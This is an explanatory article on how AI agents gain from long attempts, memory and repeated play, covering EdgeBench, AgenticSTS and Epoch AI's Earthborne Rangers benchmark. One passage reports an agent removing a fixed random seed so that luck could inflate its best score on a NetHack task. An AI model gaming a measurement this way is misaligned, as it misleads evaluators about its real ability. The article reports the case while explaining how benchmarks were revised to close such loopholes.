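*EdgeBench* measures the length of an attempt in hours. Its 134 tasks took human experts an average of 57 hours each. The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes and submit its work to a hidden judge that returns scores or diagnostics. ByteDance's team ran each of five models three times per task, for twelve hours per run, and recorded the best score so far.

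On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.5 averaged 36.8 after two hours, 42.1 after four, 44.5 after six and 48.4 after twelve. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest final average, at 51.3. Progress on single tasks was uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the averages over all 134 tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)ᵇ)

S(t) is the average score after t hours, Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, and tmid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling. The exponent b determines how sharply the score rises around that point. For GPT-5.5, the fitted values are Smax = 0.60 (on a scale of 0 to 1), tmid = 0.9 hours and b = 0.53. At 12 hours, (0.9/12)^0.53 is about 0.25, so the curve gives 0.60/1.25, or 0.48, close to the measured score of 48.4 out of 100. At 24 hours it gives 0.51. Reaching 0.55 would take about 83 hours.

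The figures beyond twelve hours are extrapolations, though the team also ran two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks and found a curve of the same form. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted scores for the rest of the twelve hours to within one point on average. But three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the team's formula. The data therefore support diminishing returns much more strongly than they support this formula or its ceiling. The team treats Smax as the score attainable over the period it fitted, which may not be an absolute limit.

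*EdgeBench* includes a theory of why the curve has this shape. The theory treats a task as many small parts, where solving one part helps the agent solve others, as a working program makes later bugs easier to find. If x is the share already solved, progress is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The theory also assumes that reaching harder parts requires exponentially more searching, so progress depends on the logarithm of time. The formula follows from these two assumptions. *EdgeBench* notes that the formula can fail when a task has a strong bottleneck. One example would be an unfamiliar game in which everything depends on one undiscovered rule.

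Most EdgeBench tasks are difficult but familiar kinds of work, such as software engineering, data analysis and formal proofs. The team describes only the eight tasks with games and simulators as strongly out of distribution, because they have an enormous number of possible situations and every run is different. The rules may still be familiar, however. One task the team developed used NetHack, a 1987 game that players have documented in great detail. After twelve hours, GPT-5.5 averaged 39.1 on games and 65.0 on software, though the scoring scales are not directly comparable. EdgeBench therefore provides good evidence about long attempts at difficult work, but much weaker evidence about tasks with unfamiliar rules.

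The best score so far can also rise through luck alone. While developing the NetHack task, the team saw an agent remove a fixed random seed, which made its results more variable and gave it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The team revised or excluded tasks with such problems.

Part of the improvement comes from using feedback. In one twelve-hour run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves from detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. The judge scored each component separately, and those scores showed that the largest error was in the calculated motion of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that component and raised its score from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions, within an hour. A single overall score would have made the error much harder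 to locate.

Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, GPT-5.5 (released April 2026) gained about eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex (released September 2025). Later models improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, and the number of submissions does not explain the faster gains.

### Why long attempts stall

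Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal in a long task. If each step succeeds with probability a and a single error ruins the whole task, the chance of completing n steps is aⁿ, and the longest task with an even chance of success has about 0.69/(1 − a) steps. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes that task ten times as long, from about 69 steps to about 693.

Correcting errors has the same effect. If an agent with 99 per cent accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the agent can again manage about 693 steps. Repairs use tokens, which is one reason a larger budget can let an agent complete longer tasks.

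The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, but an agent's own mistakes can lower it. If the agent misreads a price in turn 5 of Harbour and writes a plan based on it, that plan becomes part of its input in turn 6. An agent with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step completes 100 steps without error 37 per cent of the time. If its accuracy drops to 97 per cent for the last 50 steps, this falls to 13 per cent. Fresh attempts avoid the problem because they discard the earlier errors, though they also discard any useful work.

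Models also stop exploring before they run out of tokens. After each unsuccessful answer, McFadyen and colleagues' harness prompted the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach, and it ended the attempt if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Even with feedback that their answers were wrong, about six in seven failed attempts on FrontierMath and nearly all of those on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way. A larger budget cannot help an agent that has stopped producing new ideas. The pattern was weaker on TerminalBench, where nearly 40 per cent of failed attempts with feedback used all their tokens.

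A longer context window helps an agent keep track of its work. EdgeBench tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though it could store files outside the window in both setups. Compaction and saved notes therefore did not fully replace the original history.

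### One long attempt or many short ones

EdgeBench also tested whether one continuous attempt beats restarts with the same total time. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after one twelve-hour attempt, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. The continuous agent kept its files and its record of what had failed, so repeated luck cannot explain the difference. The test does not separate learning from having time to build something large, since a program that takes eight hours to write can't be finished in a two-hour attempt.

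McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with tokens. They divided each benchmark's full token budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | Solved with one attempt | Solved with ten shorter attempts | Budget at which ten attempts overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
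| TerminalBench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

With smaller budgets, one long attempt did better than ten shorter ones on the first three benchmarks, because a tenth of the tokens was too few to finish the work. Exam questions need far fewer tokens, so extra attempts soon became more useful than a longer attempt. The advantage of ten attempts was generally smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt, even at the full budget.

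The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. The AI judge often graded answers too high or too low, and keeping the best of ten attempts favours answers that it graded too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which would be true if the scores were averaged instead.

In competitive programming, short attempts clearly beat longer ones. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared two methods on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, all published after the tested models were released. One method asked the model for a complete program in a single call and repeated the request independently. The other used SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model write, run and debug code over many calls. Independent calls solved more problems at every spending level up to $2 per problem, for every model and difficulty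 level. They also solved more when both methods had the same number of calls. Splitting the agent's budget among three separate runs did not close the gap.

A model can write a contest solution in one go, and the hard part is usually finding the right algorithm. When Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 classify the agents' failures, the most common problem, at 19 per cent, was an algorithm that was too slow. In another 7 per cent, the agent made small changes to an approach that could not work. A fresh call may start with a better idea. The comparison also gives independent calls an advantage, because the contest judge checks every program they produce but only one final program from a single agent run. Without such a judge, someone would have to choose among dozens of candidates.

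Dong and Shigida derived a rule for choosing between methods. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the best method for a large fixed budget is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − p)/c. This measures how much each dollar reduces the chance that every attempt fails. For example, a short attempt that costs $0.10 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a value of 1.05. A long attempt that costs $1 and succeeds half the time has a value of 0.69. A budget of $2 buys twenty short attempts, with an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, or two long ones, with a 75 per cent chance. If each short attempt succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be 33 per cent, and the long attempts would be the better choice. When short attempts cannot succeed, as with AISI's longest cyber tasks, only long ones are worth paying for.

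The same reasoning gives a test of whether a long attempt achieves more than repeated sampling. Suppose one competitor makes ten independent attempts and an equally able one makes a single attempt, with no ties. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first competitor wins ten times out of eleven. This is a lead of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An agent that learns as it works should gain more than that.

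AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a two-week programming contest held in 2022, allows such a comparison with people. Contestants wrote programs to place rectangles on a grid for the highest possible score, with no known optimum. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 later worked on the same problem in five runs each, lasting 24 hours and using up to 100 million tokens. Both improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day they were gaining less than independent attempts would have. The leading contestants started more slowly, then improved faster than independent attempts would have and overtook both agents by a wide margin. This is a single problem, and picking the human group from the final standings favours people who finished strongly. The agents also had one day rather than two weeks, although their progress had flattened by the time they stopped.

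## How lessons carry from one attempt to the next

Luck aside, an agent does better in its tenth game than in its first only if something it saw earlier changes a later decision. This takes several steps, and if the agent misses any of them, its tenth game is another independent attempt. The table shows the steps for Harbour, the shipping game in which a storm sinks uninsured ships.

### The learning loop

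| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail in Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The state of the game and any notes | A decision | The agent never buys insurance, so it never sees what insurance does |
| See the result | The effects of the decision | An observation | The agent looks only at the final score and misses the storm |
| Find the cause | Past decisions and results | An explanation | The agent blames its choice of route |
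| Record the lesson | The explanation | A note | The note says only "lost three ships in round nine" |
| Keep it | The note and a long history | A shorter history | Compaction drops the advice about insurance |
| Retrieve it | The current state and the stored notes | The relevant note in the prompt | The note appears after the storm |
| Act on it | The current state and the note | A different decision | The agent reads the note and buys another ship instead |

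These failures compound. If an agent gets each of the six steps after its first action right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a lesson changes its play only 26 per cent of the time. Perfect recording, keeping and retrieval would raise that to 51 per cent. The remaining failures would come from missed results, wrong explanations and good advice the agent did not follow.

Some agents fail before they learn anything worth storing. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, the blogger ndwang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Opus 4.6 play the game soon after its release in March, with notes that carried over between games. One boss starts a countdown and gives the player cards that delay it. Opus reasoned that it did not know what would happen at zero, decided to wait and see, and died in four turns. Neither model wrote down a question or planned a test of something it did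 not understand.

Models from late 2025 had similar trouble in SciCrafter, a benchmark based on Minecraft. According to Clauday's *SciCrafter Says Frontier Models Plateau at 26 Percent*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could run experiments and absorb the results, but struggled to work out which question to ask. Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. The blogger ddxgz relays ARC Prize's finding that models playing its puzzle games sometimes understood a local effect but failed to infer a correct general rule from it.

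A lesson also has to be general enough to use again. In ndwang's games, Sonnet wrote notes such as "I used this on turn 3. Perfect decision", which refers to a situation that will never recur. It also mentioned items it was carrying at the time, and when Opus later read those notes, it assumed it had the same items. When Generality Labs audited Epoch AI's benchmark in July 2026, it found similar faults in agents' notes, which contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Newer models can write much better notes. ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's notes unusually precise, with objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans recorded in a compact notation that the model had made up.

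Generality Labs suggested warning agents before compaction and timing it to match breaks in the game, so that they would lose less. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure how well models cope with compaction.

Notes from earlier attempts help only if the agent sees them in time. *Enabling Timely Guidance before Skill Retrieval* (2026) describes how useful experience gets buried in a large store, and proposes keeping short tips in the agent's input at all times. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) measured what retrieval adds for an embodied agent, which acts through a physical or simulated body. In 29 of 100 episodes, the agent failed in all four setups without retrieval but succeeded when the harness put retrieved experience into its input. Those episodes did not start from unusual positions, so a harder start does not explain the failures. Some of the 29 may be due to chance, since one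 setup out of five will sometimes be the only one to succeed.

Finally, the agent has to apply a lesson where it fits. In ndwang's games, Claude kept refusing new cards to keep its deck small. That is reasonable advice late in the game, but at the start the player's cards are too weak to win with.

### Memory designs

The simplest form of memory is the raw history of earlier attempts. It leaves nothing out until the context window fills up, but the one useful event may be hard to find among hundreds of thousands of tokens. Summaries are shorter, but they can omit details that turn out to matter later.

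An agent that writes its own notes can record what to do differently as well as what happened. This practice goes back to Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), in which the model criticises its own performance after an attempt and the harness adds that criticism to the prompt for the next one. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) notes that such methods generally wait for an attempt to finish before learning from it. It proposes an agent that can use a new lesson at the next step but tests it before relying on it in later attempts.

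Typed retrieval separates stored information by kind, such as rules, past events and advice. For each decision, the harness selects a few relevant items of each kind. Skill libraries store procedures that the agent can reuse. Voyager, an early example, stored them as program code, while other systems use written instructions. Most memory methods collect experience from a given set of tasks, but a new environment may not provide such a set. *DAEDALUS* (2026) therefore has the agent generate its own practice tasks.

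### Agents with and without memory

Adding a memory does not reliably improve an agent. In *From Player to Master* (2026), agents played a series of games against an opponent and updated their memory after each one. Prompting a model to keep notes helped only slightly in rock-paper-scissors and generally made results worse in a form of poker. Giving the agent the full history also worked badly in both games. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate model, MemoPilot, to write the memory. The agent's results improved consistently, although the agent had not changed.

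*AutoMem* (2026) reports a larger effect. The system repeatedly reviewed an agent's games, revised how the agent organised its files, and trained a specialist model to manage them. Performance in three long games rose to roughly two to four times its earlier level, without any change to the parameters of the model playing the games.

The benefit also depends on which model uses the notes. In *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, stored experience helped models of middling ability but made the strongest ones worse. For a strong model, the notes may add no new information and only take up space and attention. This pattern is tentative because the study tested five models, with one run per model in each condition.

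How well a memory method works also depends on the task. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared four memory methods with plain retrieval, which puts the most similar past attempts into the prompt. With a small, four-billion-parameter model, condensing past attempts into workflows or strategies could beat plain retrieval on web tasks. On tasks that required tools, several of the methods did worse than plain retrieval.

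*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined pairs of runs on AI research tasks to find out when retained experience helps. Retained experience helped when it contained something a fresh agent would struggle to rediscover in the remaining time, such as a dead end to avoid. It hurt when it preserved an early misjudgement or kept the agent on a mediocre approach that a fresh start would have improved on. Memory can therefore make successive attempts worse than independent ones.

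### AgenticSTS

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent for Slay the Spire 2 with memory layers that they could switch on and off. A typical game took about 80 minutes and 67 strategic calls to the model, while simple rules or a faster model handled roughly 500 smaller decisions. For each strategic decision, the harness wrote a new prompt from five layers, with no transcript of earlier decisions:

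1. fixed instructions;
2. the current state and the legal actions;
3. facts about the relevant cards, items and enemies;
4. summaries of past games;
5. skills, which are pieces of tactical advice with conditions that trigger them.

One skill, for example, is to hold back the most important cards on turns 2, 5, 8 and 11 against a boss that uses up certain cards on those turns. This is much more useful than a record of having lost to the boss.

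The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one character and the easiest difficulty. The agent played ten games in each of five conditions, with the first two layers always on. The stored notes did not change between games. In the table, a win scores 100 points, and a loss scores the floor reached plus about 17 points for each boss defeated.

| Condition | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, filtered rules, no summaries or skills | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
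| Full prompt, no summaries or skills | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and skills written by people | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people, and summaries of past games | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The largest difference came with the skills, and the summaries added no wins, but chance could easily explain both results. For 3 wins against 6, Cheng and colleagues calculated a p-value of about 0.37, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the two conditions were equally good. Pooling the conditions gives 18 wins in 30 games with skills and 7 in 20 without, with a p-value of about 0.15. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between win rates of 30 and 60 per cent would require more than 40 games per condition.

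People wrote the skills in two conditions and the templates in the third, so the experiment is a better test of whether advice helps an agent than of whether the agent can learn from its own games.

In a second experiment, some agents could update their summaries and skills after each game. Agents moved up a difficulty level after a win and retried the same level after a loss. Those that updated their notes reached levels 6 to 8 out of 10, while the others reached only levels 2 to 4. But these are the highest levels attempted, and the series contained different numbers of games. Because a loss never moved an agent down, a longer series gave it more chances to climb. If every level were equally hard, an agent that won 30 per cent of its games would reach level 6 after about 20 games without learning anything.

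Notes derived from Gemini's games did not reliably help other models. They raised Qwen 3.6 27B's average score from 14.6 to 26.9 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 41.3 to 33.8. Each model played five games with the notes and five without, and neither won any.

Cheng and colleagues also ran two public agents that keep a growing history. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost all five of their games. In the longest game, one agent's prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens, while the strategic prompts in AgenticSTS stayed near 5,000. The long history may not have caused the losses, because these agents differed from AgenticSTS in many other ways, and one of them often attempted invalid actions.

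The easiest difficulty has since become a poor test of memory for the best models. Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou lists an October 2026 report in which leading models won over 90 per cent of games at that setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro had won 60 per cent using stored skills, though with a different harness.

### Exploration

An agent cannot learn that a strategy works without trying it. Suppose a game offers 32 starting decks, eight of them good, and allows eight practice games. If the agent tries eight different decks at random, its chance of trying at least one good deck is 1 − C(24, 8)/C(32, 8), or about 93 per cent. If it picks one deck at random and plays it in all eight games, the chance is 25 per cent. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck in Earthborne Rangers, and the agents of July 2026 tried few of them.

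The agent must also recognise a good deck, which is harder when scores depend partly on luck. Suppose the decks' true average scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck varies the score of each game with a standard deviation of 2 points. After eight practice games, the agent picks the deck with the best average so far.

| Decks tried | Games with each deck | Expected advantage over a random deck |
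|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 point |
| 1 | 8 | none |

If luck played no part, trying eight decks would give an advantage of 2.8 points. Trying many decks is still the best policy here, although each result is unreliable. The calculation assumes that the agent plays every deck equally well from the start. If a strong deck takes several games to master, the agent has a reason to repeat it.

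Small differences between decks take many games to detect. If two decks' true averages differ by one point, playing one game with each identifies the better deck only 64 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 22 games with each.

Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), agents played 30 runs of 50 rounds, choosing which of two other agents to give work to. In most runs, they settled on one within a few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse choice. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, kept exploring and then mostly chose the better one.

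*Look Before You Leap* (May 2026) had models explore an environment without a task and measured what share of preset checkpoints they reached. Qwen3-4B reached 28.5 per cent, but only 18.8 per cent after reinforcement learning on tasks, so training a model to complete tasks can make it explore less. The study also found that poor exploration could lower performance on later tasks.

Agents that keep experience between attempts can improve early and then stop discovering new strategies, as *APEX* (2026) describes. *APEX* addresses this with a map of strategies, including those the agent noticed in earlier attempts but never tried, and uses it to steer later attempts towards the less explored ones.

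In March, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) compared models with people. When two options were rewarded equally often, Gemini 2.5 on its least random setting chose the first one 61 per cent of the time on average. The standard deviation between runs was 44 percentage points, compared with 18 for people. It would have been about 49 points if every run had chosen only one option throughout, so most runs must have stuck almost entirely to one option. This did not reduce the models' rewards because the options were equally good. When one option was better, models usually found it but rarely checked the other again.

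Earlier work suggests that both prompts and training can help models explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that prompts could make models explore, but the models still struggled to distinguish options with similar rewards. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit problems performed almost as well as the standard algorithms. Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-4B are well behind the leading models of autumn 2026, so results from them may not describe how newer models explore.

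### Is memory the only problem?

The Decoder presented AgenticSTS as evidence that the problem is less the model than the information it carries forward from earlier moves. Researchers could test this by having the same agent play without notes, with its own notes, and with an expert's notes.

If an expert's notes improve an agent's results but its own notes do not, the agent can follow good advice but is failing to write it. A better format or a reminder to revise old notes might fix this. But if the agent keeps attributing its losses to the wrong decision, storing its notes better won't correct that mistake.

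If neither set of notes helps, the harness may be retrieving them at the wrong time. A researcher can check this by putting the relevant instruction into the prompt just before the decision. If the agent still plays badly, either the instruction leaves out something important or the agent cannot follow it. Better memory would not fix the second problem.

Several results fit the first pattern. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a finding from the SkillsBench benchmark that carefully prepared skills raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that in Slay the Spire 2, a system called DemoEvolve used human demonstrations to improve an agent's harness, which raised the average floor the agent reached from 18.2 to 28.8. In Earthborne Rangers, however, the agents of July 2026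 played well below expert level even with an expert's strategy guide, so producing advice was not their only difficulty.

MemoPilot and AutoMem are better evidence for the memory explanation, because both improved results without changing the model that played. The information the agent carried forward had limited its performance. But both also trained a model to manage the memory, so deciding what to carry forward was itself a skill that training improved.

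Other failures have little to do with memory. One character in ndwang's games has a companion that absorbs damage, and strengthening it improves both defence and attack. The prompt on every turn included an explanation of how the companion worked. In four games with this character, neither Claude model built its strategy around the companion, and neither beat the first boss. Four games is a small sample, but a better memory would not have given the models any information they lacked.

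A text-adventure experiment suggests that both the model and the harness matter. The blogger derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a harness that makes the agent state hypotheses, choose informative actions, and update a map of causes and effects. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete the dungeon with it, just after some changes to the harness. Rerunning the earlier models on the revised harness would show how much of the success came from the new model.

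## Repeated play of an unfamiliar board game

EBR-bench, Epoch AI's benchmark based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, covers every step of learning from experience. An agent plays the opening of the game repeatedly, keeps its own notes, and must work out for itself what earns points. In July 2026, the leading models played no better after thirty games than at the start. By October, several were improving with practice, and GPT-6 Astra had found a way to reach a perfect score.

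### Why Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI wanted a game at which models start out weak but nothing obvious prevents them from improving. It chose Earthborne Rangers, an obscure game, which made it less likely that a model had memorised good play. Nearly everything in the game happens on cards, which the harness can describe in text, so weak vision is unlikely to be the main cause of a low score. The game is also long and mixes strategy with tactics. Models were already fairly good at one-off puzzle games, so those would have left less improvement to measure.

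The player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and pursues objectives. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days, but the benchmark uses only the first five. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play these five days, so thirty playthroughs would take 60 to 120 hours. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

Epoch AI treats the game as a stand-in for learning on the job. A model that could learn unfamiliar work while doing it would be useful even if it started badly. It would also be harder to test for safety, because it could acquire a dangerous ability after testing. Using the game as a stand-in assumes that the results carry over to jobs. Jobs rarely have the fixed rules and numerical score that make the game easier to learn, but a model usually knows more about a job from its training.

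### What the agent gets

The score is the number of objectives the agent completes, out of 21. The objectives are missions, rewards to unlock, and notable events in the story. Each is worth just under five percentage points.

The agent's instructions explain how scoring works but do not list the objectives, so the agent has to discover them. It can therefore learn something definite from practice. If it finds an objective in its third game, it can write it down and pursue it directly in its ninth.

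The instructions also contain a shortened rulebook and a guide to the tools. The agent can look up cards, see an image of the map, and use a text-based route finder if it has trouble reading the map. The full rulebook, a glossary and a guide to the digital version are available as files. Only the agent's notes directory reliably preserves specific information between games and whenever the harness compacts the history.

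In the July experiments, each agent played either 10 or 30 games. Epoch AI told it that only the last fifth would count and that it should maximise its score in those games, and encouraged it to take notes. An agent with 30 games therefore had 24 uncounted games in which it could try anything.

### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch AI published scores over 30 playthroughs for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models' scores stayed roughly flat and far below 20, the score of one expert human player. That player had recently completed 95 per cent of the objectives and described the game from memory, so the score shows what is possible rather than what a typical player achieves.

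Epoch AI guessed that a new human player would complete between 0 and 8 objectives in a first game, usually towards the lower end, and expected the models to beat many such players at first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, but they did better from their first game and their scores rose no faster with practice. The improvement between generations was also uncertain, since GPT-5.2 was plausibly about as good as GPT-5.5.

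The first version of the benchmark used only one to three runs per model, so a flat curve does not rule out some improvement. If luck varies the score of each game with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the difference between the average scores of the first six and last six games of a run has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2.3 objectives. A real gain of 2 could easily go unnoticed in one run. Three flat curves together are better evidence, but on the same assumption they would still be compatible with an average gain of about 1.

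However, noise could not plausibly have hidden progress towards the expert's level, so repeated play clearly did not turn these three models from weak players into strong ones.

### Losing cards, losing time

The agents' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue, the damage that removes cards from the player's deck and so brings the end of the in-game day closer. Each round, an expert uses few resources to deal with hostile creatures and obstacles before pursuing objectives. The agents often rushed towards an objective, took avoidable fatigue and left useful resources unused.

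Epoch AI measured how much fatigue each kind of player took per round and how many rounds a day that allowed. The last column is the rounds per day multiplied by the five days of a playthrough.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 | about 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 | about 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 | about 27 |

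The two models had about half as many rounds as the expert. These figures fit a simple formula. A player starts with a 24-card deck, and if one card leaves it each round through ordinary play, a player who takes f fatigue per round has 24/(1 + f) rounds in a day. This gives 15 rounds for f = 0.6 and 7.7 for f = 2.1.

Under the formula, early improvements in tactics add fewer rounds than later ones. An agent that closed half the gap to the expert, from 2.1 to 1.35, would get about 10 rounds a day, which recovers only a third of the missing rounds. A flat score could therefore hide slow improvement in tactics, but the fatigue figures would show it, and they did not improve with practice either.

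Fatigue alone can be a misleading measure, as one exception shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro took very little fatigue from game 21 to game 24 because it had decided to move on to the scored games and was ending each practice game as quickly as it could, by means that caused no fatigue. It had not become more careful, and it wasted the last four of its 24 practice games.

### The same deck again

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, which Epoch AI considers the most important decision of the game. The strongest deck might allow a maximum score twice that of the weakest. A player chooses among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 broad types of deck. With 24 practice games, an agent could have tried three-quarters of these types once.

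Each model's most-used type accounted for between 50 and 100 per cent of its practice games. If anything, the newer models experimented less. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

Yet Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.1, whose weaker play outweighed the benefit of trying many decks. A player who loses half of each day to fatigue may not be able to tell a good deck from a bad one, because poor tactics make every deck look mediocre. Playing a mediocre deck also hides any improvement in tactics.

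### Playing with an expert's advice

The strategy guide mentioned earlier tested whether agents could play well using what someone else had learned. It contained all the tactical and strategic advice one experienced player could think of. With it, agents gained 2 to 3.5 objectives over the ordinary ten-game setup, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key.

Even with sound general advice, such as "Deal with threats before pursuing objectives", the player must judge which threats matter in this round and which cards to use on them. Epoch AI's step-by-step guide of 27 July, which raised scores by more, also recommends a specific deck.

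The larger effect shows that the agents could follow a plan better than they could apply principles. It does not show that they could have devised such a plan from experience, which is what the benchmark tests.

In July, Epoch AI asked whether models would go through a period when notes they were given improved their play but they could not yet write such notes themselves. In its results, the models of the time fit that description. The guide helped them a little, but eight or more practice games with their own notes hardly helped.

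### How the measurement changed

Epoch AI revised the benchmark several times over the following three months, so scores from different months are not always comparable. Some of the changes also affect how much learning the benchmark can detect.

| Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1 July | First version: the average of the last fifth of the games counts; one to three runs per model |
| 27 July | The better of the last two games counts; at least ten runs per model; the learning score; the new strategy guide; compaction near 90 per cent of the context window instead of at 250,000 tokens |
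| 11 August | Each model runs at both compaction settings, and the better result counts |
| 21 August | The instructions state more clearly that the agent must discover the objectives |
| 27 August | A repair to a fault in the game software |
| 22 September | One card banned; five runs per model; compaction back at 250,000 tokens, except for Claude Fable models; an optional harness with several agents |

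The September version was still current in early December.

On 27 July, Epoch AI began counting the better of two games, to match the rules of a study with human players. If scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, this change would raise a model's score by 1.1 objectives on average, even if the model learned nothing and played exactly as before. Epoch AI warns against comparing results across the two versions.

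The compaction setting had a surprisingly large effect on two models. Compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 points, or 2.8 objectives, which is about as large as the effect of an expert's strategy guide in July. Earlier compaction lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points, or 2.5 objectives. The other three models that Epoch AI tested did slightly better with earlier compaction: Claude Opus 5 by 0.9 objectives, Opus 4.8 by 0.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol by less than 0.1.

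### A separate run without practice

The learning score is the most important addition. Epoch AI calculates it by running the same model in two ways. In one run, the agent plays ten games and only the last two count. In the other, it plays two games and is told to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the better score from the last two games of the ten-game run minus the better score from the two-game run.

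Suppose an agent scores 7 and 9 in the last two games of its long run, and 6 and 8 in its short run. Its learning score is the better score from the long run minus the better score from the short run, 9 − 8, or 1 objective. Picking the better of two games inflates both figures through luck, but subtracting one from the other largely cancels this inflation, and cancels it completely if practice does not change how much the scores vary.

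Comparing two separate runs is better than comparing early and late games in the same run, because an agent has no reason to try hard in a practice game. An agent that experiments with odd decks for eight games and then returns to its usual play would seem to have improved. So would one that ended its practice games early, as Gemini did. In the shorter run, every game counts, so the agent has a reason to play its best from the start.

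The agent can still learn during the short run by taking notes in its first game and using them in its second. The learning score therefore measures the benefit of eight extra games and misses anything the agent picks up in the first one. The score also cannot distinguish between what the agent learned from its notes and what survived in compacted histories.

A learning score is negative when eight games of practice make an agent play worse, for example because its notes contain a mistaken rule that a fresh agent would not follow. At the end of July, the scores Epoch AI had measured were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

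Longer practice did not change this. From late July, Epoch AI also ran a version with 18 games instead of 10, doubling the practice games from eight to sixteen. It dropped these runs in September because the extra games had consistently made little difference and cost a great deal.

### Fifteen people and the same rulebook

The single expert in July had shown how well a person could play, but not how fast people learn. From 15 July to 15 August, Epoch AI had 15 people play the game under conditions as close as possible to the agents'. They used a text-based website built on the same game software, with colours and boxes that made the cards easier to read. They had the same information as the agents, and Epoch AI strongly discouraged them from looking for help online, where there was little to find.

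Like the agents, participants could play ten games, of which only the last two counted. They could stop practising earlier if they announced in advance which two games would count. This prevented them from picking their best games afterwards.

The participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A best score of 10 or more, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", added 25 per cent to their pay, and a score of 15 or more, labelled "expert performance", added 50 per cent. Someone who used all 60 hours would have earned $1,800, or $2,700 with the full bonus, so the participants had good reason to take their time and keep improving.

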